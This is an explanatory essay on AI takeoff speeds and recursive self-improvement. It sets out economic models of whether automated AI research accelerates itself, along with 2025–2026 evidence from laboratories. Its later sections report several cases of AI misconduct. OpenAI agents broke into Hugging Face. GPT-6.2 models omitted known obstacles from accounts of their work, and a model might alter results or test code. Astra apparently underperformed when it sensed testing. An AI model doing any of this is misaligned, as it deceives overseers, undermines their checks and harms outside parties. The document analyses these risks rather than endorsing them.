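The mistake weakens Kokotajlo's argument but doesn't refute its conclusion. He still thought that a company with 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. His model gives a rough estimate of how much progress this would take. If 30 years' worth of private ideas is enough, and the leader finds 30% of its new ideas itself and gets the rest from public research, it gains the advantage once it has covered 100 years' worth of progress at the old pace and everyone else has covered 70. If it finds only 10% itself, everyone else would have to cover 270 years' worth before the gap was large enough.

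In this calculation, the leader ends up equally far ahead whether the takeoff lasts two years or twenty, so a takeoff can be both gradual and local. But the model assumes that the leader's ideas never leak and that nobody else discovers them independently, which is much more plausible over two years than over twenty. It also assumes that the leader can keep up its share of the research while its rivals build research AIs of their own. The 30-year figure is the least certain part because it comes from a rough guess about wars between industrial countries. Kokotajlo returned to the subject in 2025 in an exchange with the researcher Tom Davidson about leads over the whole economy.

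Secrecy is also in tension with Christiano's test. World output can double in four years only if people use AI on a huge scale. Developers usually achieve that by selling access to their AI, which also helps rivals copy it. A leader could avoid this by selling only what its AI makes, such as medicines, software or chip designs, and keeping the AI that does its research inside the company. Even then, several years of extraordinary growth would give rivals and governments time to see what was happening and try to stop it.

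## 2023 to 2026: models of whether automated AI research would accelerate itself

Christiano and Kokotajlo had argued about takeoff mostly by comparing AI with past technologies and economies. From 2023, economists and forecasters tried to calculate whether AI research would speed itself up, using equations economists had developed for research in general. Their models replace Bostrom's recalcitrance, which he gave no way to measure, with quantities researchers can try to estimate.

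Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built one of the first such models and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). He assumed that an AI's abilities depend on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. As this product grows, AI can do a larger share of mental work, including research on chips and algorithms, which makes the product grow faster. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of mental work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years. Takeoff as Bostrom defines it begins roughly when this period ends.

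Davidson's model includes rising spending on chips. Most later work is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code on a fixed stock of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on this case because a laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while new chips take years. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

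### The core equation

Many of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time efficiency doubles.

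With human researchers alone, progress therefore slows unless their number keeps growing. But suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the compute available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C·A, and

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each improvement adds more research labour than the next one requires. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

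Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), express this condition using the ratio r = λ/β. Ord also uses r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values usually differ.

| λ | β | λ/β | 1+λ−β | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | About 13% shorter than the last |
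| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | About 7% shorter than the last |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | About 7% longer than the last |

If λ/β is above 1, research keeps accelerating, but not necessarily quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for recent software progress. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, progress reaches ten times its starting speed after about 2.6 years. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it takes about five years, although λ/β is the same. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.4, λ/β is below 1 and progress slows, so the eleventh doubling takes twice as long as the first.

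### Diminishing returns and the estimates of r

The usual objection is that research gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and other economists showed in 2020 that farming, drug development and computer hardware have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some of its easy, one-time gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the examples of removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

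Defenders of the models reply that β already includes this effect. The question is whether AI labour would grow fast enough to outweigh it, and researchers can look for an answer in past growth rates. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, extra research effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Eth and Davidson's r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

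This answers the objection only if β stays about the same. If the remaining ideas are much harder to find than those of the past decade, a historical estimate of r will be too high. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. They also accept that nobody knows how far away those limits are.

Tadepalli collects the published estimates and adds his own.

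| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Growth in efficiency compared with growth in research effort | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
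| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models is the most relevant to today's AI, and its whole range is above 1. Their range for another field of AI is 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

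The λ of 1.40 found in the data is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord, Tadepalli and others assume that λ can't be above 1, since researchers get in each other's way. If r stays the same but λ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17, and if λ is 0.6 it takes about three years.

The data also have weaknesses that could push r either way. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by the names on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields who contributed. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and including later improvements, such as teaching it to use tools, could raise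 r. Economists have tested these equations mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether the equations work for a research force that doubles every few weeks.

Even without any feedback, full automation could speed up research a great deal. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use none of its compute to serve customers. If a laboratory went from 5,000 researchers to 2 million, the core equation with λ = 0.6 would give progress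 36 times as fast, assuming the researchers had everything else they needed.

### Waiting for chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes compute. Millions of automated researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far labour can replace compute. They combine the two into a single measure of research effort:

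F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, γ is the weight it carries, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Suppose that K and labour, L, start at 1 and have equal weight, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

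If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is 1, only labour's share of the effort counts, and (1−γ)λ must exceed β. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and equal weights, (1−γ)λ is 0.3, so a loop that would accelerate with σ above 1 slows down instead. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

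They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if firms can easily substitute compute for labour, they should have bought much more compute per employee. The four firms did, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its best models, rather than on its total compute. Those models keep growing, so each such experiment needs more and more compute. On this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore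 support opposite answers, depending on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model.

The data are too weak to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each firm in each year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that a firm can run the same number of large experiments every year, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

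Better software does not remove this bottleneck. It reduces the compute needed for experiments and for full-sized models by the same proportion, so a laboratory that uses all its training compute can still run only as many full-sized experiments as before. Learning more from small experiments would help, and AI might be good at that. Researchers already use very small models to predict some properties of large ones.

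A related problem is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining had become 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If both are at 100, doubling A changes nothing until the laboratory has more compute. More hopefully, they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

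### More able or cheaper to run

The core equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. In his model, capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of compute. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

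If AI can do 90% of the tasks and compute is unlimited, the human staff can concentrate on the remaining 10%, but their labour eventually limits research. Research can grow at most tenfold if each task needs its fixed share of work, or a hundredfold if tasks can partly replace each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI can do every task, but the available compute supplies only nine times as much labour as the human staff, total research is at most ten times what the staff could do alone. Making the AI able to do more kinds of task spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding labour.

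In symbols, a 1% improvement in the technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. An explosion requires

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. The expression for efficiency is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI. The expression for capability is new, and Tadepalli needed a way to measure it without a list of all research tasks.

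Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. From the spread of lengths among the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, Tadepalli concluded that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could still do. He attributed a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

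His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above 1, though efficiency only just. To account for uncertainty, he drew random values for his inputs 200,000 times, and both results were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency would be the obstacle, since it was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model.

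The estimate for capability depends heavily on how well METR's tasks represent AI research in general. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied could still limit acceleration even in a draw where both conditions hold. But the model may also understate acceleration, because it treats an AI that is much better than any person at choosing what to work on as merely more efficient at that task, although such judgement might be worth more than any number of extra researchers.

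### The time for one trip round the loop

In the core equation, each improvement immediately starts helping with the next. If λ exceeds β, efficiency then becomes infinite at a finite date, as in Solomonoff's model. Few people in the field, if any, expect this to happen literally, and Ord shows that even the idealised result depends on ignoring how long each round of improvement takes.

A laboratory has to design, train and start using a new model before that model can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If every generation takes six months, capability reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years. This growth is far faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at every date.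 The equivalent equation without a delay, dA/dt = A² with time measured in six-month units, reaches infinity after six months.

Growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the laboratory completes infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the time per generation must shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all finish within two years. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The size of each improvement hardly matters, since adding just one unit of capability per generation would produce an asymptote in the first case.

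Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite a model's surrounding program in seconds, but that is only a small part of making a better researcher, and the gains would soon run out. Chan and colleagues point out that large training runs can take three months or more, though a laboratory might shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained.

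Ord instead expects progress to pass through several phases, starting with exponential growth at human speed. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and progress finally levels off as the technology nears its limits. A steadily rising growth rate would therefore not show that AI was heading for a vertical asymptote. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would still be finite at every date.

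The process could still be fast. As Ord points out, running today's research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues study the loop as it exists today, when people still do much of the work. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or compute. Chan and colleagues treat this as necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. It isn't sufficient, because the acceleration could be very gradual.

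They follow the loop one link at a time and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose that 1% more efficient algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. Multiplying the two links gives a loop strength of 0.6. Existing discoveries also affect later ones directly. If β is 0.4, that effect adds another 0.6, and the total of 1.2 is above the threshold of 1. Because the loop strength is a product, one weak link can bring the total below the threshold. If 1% more capable AI raised the rate of discovery by only 0.1%, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow.

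To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds as much. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that doubling effort doubles efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must then double research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

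Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much each point adds to productivity, so they make a rough estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In 2026, staff at Anthropic said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because the staff were judging their own productivity. The figure also covers only people's own tasks, which are just part of what research requires.

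The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so each point may be worth more for the latest models. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have been worth almost 19%. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Their result is a reason to doubt that the acceleration has started, but it doesn't show that the loop is far from the threshold.

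The loop may also speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes whose costs add up, and AI can improve only one of them. If they start out equally expensive and AI makes one 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Further improvements to the same process then barely reduce the total. During a growth spurt, a laboratory could wrongly conclude that its research would keep accelerating.

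### Better at research, but not at everything else

AI might also get rapidly better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones are part of the self-improvement loop. If better algorithms keep improving an AI's research skills but improve its other skills less and less, AI research can accelerate with little effect on the economy.

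This could happen because AI research gives quick and clear feedback. An AI can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster, whereas a result in biology may take months and still be hard to interpret. However, Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers already work around this shortage by having models learn from their own successful attempts, but it is unclear how widely that method works.

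Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check, such as software and mathematics. It could become broad if an AI searching for better algorithms found one that let models learn new skills from very few examples. Until then, a company might be far ahead of its rivals in AI research and still offer customers little that its rivals could not.

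### One pool of researchers

Most of these models describe a single pool of compute and research labour, which could belong to one company or to the whole world. Whitfill and Wu model four separate firms, but in their equations each firm's algorithms depend only on its own research, so no firm learns from a competitor's papers. A finding that automated research would accelerate itself therefore shows that progress would be fast, but not that one project would keep a lead.

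The estimates of r also come from whole fields, in which researchers everywhere build on each other's work. Suppose a company does 10% of all AI research and everyone shares ideas freely. If the company doubles its own research labour, total labour rises by only 10%, and with λ = 0.6 progress speeds up by about 6%, compared with 52% if everyone's labour doubles. An r above 1 for a whole field is therefore compatible with Hanson's view that the industry could take off even though no company could do so alone.

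The equations can still show how the gap between two companies would grow if they shared nothing. In this example, λ is again 0.6 and β is 0.4, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and the follower has the same compute as the leader but is six months behind. The leader's software is 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's at the start, nine times as efficient after two years, and 59 times as efficient after two and a half years, although the follower is still six months behind.

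Because progress is proportional to C^λ, a follower with twice as much compute improves about 1.5 times as fast as the leader did at the same level, and it overtakes the leader after about a year without copying anything. Extra compute helps even more if experiments are a bottleneck. A local takeoff of this kind therefore depends on who owns the chips as well as on who starts first. The equations also leave out the possibility that a follower buys, copies or steals the leader's software, which would let it catch up even with less compute.

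## 2025 to 2026: what is measured inside the laboratories and outside them

Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate the strength of the self-improvement loop from what Anthropic's staff believed about their own productivity. Their estimate was 9% per point of capability, below the threshold of about 15%. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published more of their own figures, but most of these measure how much of the research AI does, not how fast the research is going.

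Suppose a laboratory hands half of its research tasks to AI, and its staff divide their time among the other half. If every kind of task has to get done, the pace of progress doubles. It then stays at that level until AI takes over more of the work, whereas an intelligence explosion needs the pace to keep rising. If ideas have meanwhile become twice as hard to find, progress is no faster than it was before AI took over half the tasks.

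### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

This figure measures the level of automation and probably overstates it. An engineer may spend an hour deciding what a program should do and another checking the result, but if Claude wrote the program, all the code counts as Claude's. If writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time and now took none, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, or less after counting the time people spend reading Claude's code.

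In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index also measures automation, but it is a better measure because it covers research work as a whole and not just code. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models consistently overrate Claude's part in the work, the 26% is too high, but much of the rise since February could still be real.

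A share of 26% would not speed up research much. If Claude did that part of the work unaided and the staff concentrated on the other 74%, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since supervision takes time. In a system card of September 2026 (the safety report published with a new model), Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is consistent with the index.

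That finding is the most direct evidence from inside a laboratory about the rate of progress, and it counts against the view that an intelligence explosion had already begun. It is much weaker evidence about 2027. If Claude's share rose by another 26 points every six months, the same calculation would give a pace 2.1 times the original in February 2027 and 4.5 times in August. The pace rises so sharply because automation has little effect until people do only a small part of the work. But the share may not keep rising steadily, because the tasks left to people are likely to be the hardest to automate.

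Anthropic also tests how much each model can speed up a program that trains a small language model. Its system cards report an average speed-up of about threefold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and 16.5-fold for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Anthropic estimated that a person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The results show rapid improvement in one research skill, but they don't mean that Anthropic's own training runs became 16 times faster, because its engineers had already spent years making that code more efficient.

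### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI itself judged that the system met the definition. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

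Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. These tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition, and the figure leaves out the tasks that failed. If 60% of such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% would have succeeded without help. How much this matters depends on the kind of help. An agent that needs one sentence of advice after five hours has still saved most of a working day, but one that needs an expert to find a hidden mistake may have saved no time.

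The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Like the intervention figure, these results measure how much AI can do, so flat results would mean that newer models had not been taking over more of the company's research. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that OpenAI's models made on other tests over the same period. One explanation is that test problems are neater than real ones, which come with unclear goals, undocumented code and no score at the end.

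Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as its first model trained with other models playing a significant role in supervision. This is a clear case of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but OpenAI did not say how much time this saved.

The companies' leaders used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) differently that month. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI, as quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, said that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The two statements can both be true because only Amodei's covers research that people still direct.

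### What OpenAI's "High" rating means

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and described it as the first model released outside the company to reach that level. Sol fell below that level, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported.

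The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model is High in self-improvement if, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The level above, Critical, means fully automated AI research. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping that up for several months. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

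High therefore measures how much help AI gives, while the fivefold test for Critical measures the pace of progress. The gap between them is large. If the assistant is worth as much as the researcher, High amounts to doubling the research staff, which would make progress about 1.5 times as fast in the core equation with λ = 0.6. Making progress five times as fast by adding labour alone would take nearly 15 times the staff, even if they never had to wait for compute.

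The November rating may not follow exactly the 2025 standard. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The announced changes mainly concerned monitoring, cybersecurity and keeping models within set limits.

OpenAI based the rating on five tests, which the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes:

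- In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing version does.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained model at a particular task, with fixed limits on time and compute.
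- In MLE-Bench Revised, it builds and refines models for machine-learning competitions.

The improvement on NanoGPT struck thezvi most. He called it "a huge jump" and took it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from being of little use at a task to being very useful. He did not think the five tests gave a full picture without the experience of people using the model inside OpenAI.

In all five tests, the model is given the problem, and there is a definite way to check its answer. The tests are good evidence of the narrow abilities that Cunningham and colleagues expected to improve first. They don't measure whether a model would choose worthwhile experiments or notice that a line of research was a dead end. If those judgements come to limit progress, improvements in the abilities the tests measure will speed up research less and less.

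OpenAI also reports in the card that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. A researcher who can't rely on an agent's account of an experiment has to check it, which uses up some of the time saved. OpenAI also considered the possibility that a model could alter results or test code. The changes might look like ordinary work, pass human review and end up in the research behind later models. A laboratory that checks less in order to speed up a self-improvement loop may therefore carry errors from one model to the next.

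GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being tested. thezvi suspected that it had done worse than it could on the biology tests for this reason, though he had no proof. If a model did the same on research tests, its scores would understate its ability.

### Cheaper to run

OpenAI's November release also provides some evidence on the cost of running AI, which Tadepalli identified as the most likely obstacle to an explosion. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only eleven weeks earlier.

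OpenAI cut the price of ordinary input and output by only 20%, which alone would have lowered the cost to 80% of its earlier level. The cost fell below 33% of that level, so most of the saving came from using the model differently or using less of it. Fewer tokens per task would explain much of the rest, and so would the steeper discount on text that the model has already processed.

If the compute needed for research tasks fell by the same amount, a laboratory could run three times as many automated researchers on the same chips. But a customer's bill doesn't measure compute, and OpenAI chose which tests to report. The gain was also smaller on GDPval v2, OpenAI's test of long professional projects, where the new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher with 22% fewer output tokens. One release isn't enough to tell whether costs fall faster as AI does more of the research.

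### Is progress getting faster?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used for their threshold, is one way to measure the pace of progress from outside the laboratories. Its publisher, Epoch AI, put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The pace hardly changed even though, over the same period, Anthropic's use of Claude went from modest assistance to leading a quarter of its research.

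Epoch did find an earlier speedup in the index, whose best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. AI still wrote very little of the laboratories' code at that time, so automated research is unlikely to have caused the speedup.

Even if the pace of progress is steady, AI may now supply part of the yearly growth in research effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it.

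The index could also miss an acceleration inside the companies, because it covers models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safety requirements, which have included pauses in training, slow its releases. OpenAI calculated its own version of the index for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the results were too few for thezvi to tell whether the model was on or above the earlier trend.

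### Tests and interviews by outsiders

All the figures for automation so far come from the companies that sell the models. They have commercial reasons to report high numbers, but staff can also misjudge their own speed in good faith. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown figure is out of date. The misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys in which staff estimate how much AI helps them.

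Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research as a whole in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

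In this experiment, the agents could turn a research question into working programs without help, which used to take up much of a researcher's time, but they could not produce a result that an expert would accept. The share of merged code does not distinguish between these two abilities. A company with such agents could run many more experiments, but its experienced researchers would have to sort through the output, so their time would limit how much useful research the company produced.

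Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly, particularly if it differs from theirs. Newer models have since appeared, so the finding describes agents of mid-2026 rather than a lasting limit. It supports the view that those agents were much better at engineering than at research judgement.

In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees broadly expected AI to progress from an assistant to a developer that works on its own, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

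The companies' researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they also work among people who tend to believe in rapid progress, so it is hard to know whose opinion should count for more. The interviews collected predictions and did not measure the current level of automation or the pace of research.

Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. That would make it harder for rivals to catch up and make public measurements less informative. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it had released externally, so an unreleased model could have reached that level earlier.

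In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly still selling their strong coding models. The researchers' expectation is more likely to come true once a laboratory gains more from using a model for research than from selling it.

### The economy outside

Outside the laboratories, the use of AI was growing much more slowly. The share of US businesses that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. Because this figure measures only adoption, a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

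The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with annual revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The closest comparison with the laboratories comes from software, because they report their largest gains in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before.

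One explanation for the gap between laboratories and the economy is that the laboratories are ahead. They can use new models before anyone else, their staff are unusually good at working with them, and they can rebuild their methods around AI without asking customers or regulators. A hospital or a bank has to change procedures that many people depend on. On this view, other firms will see similar gains after a few years, as factories did after they replaced steam engines with electric motors and rearranged their machinery to suit.

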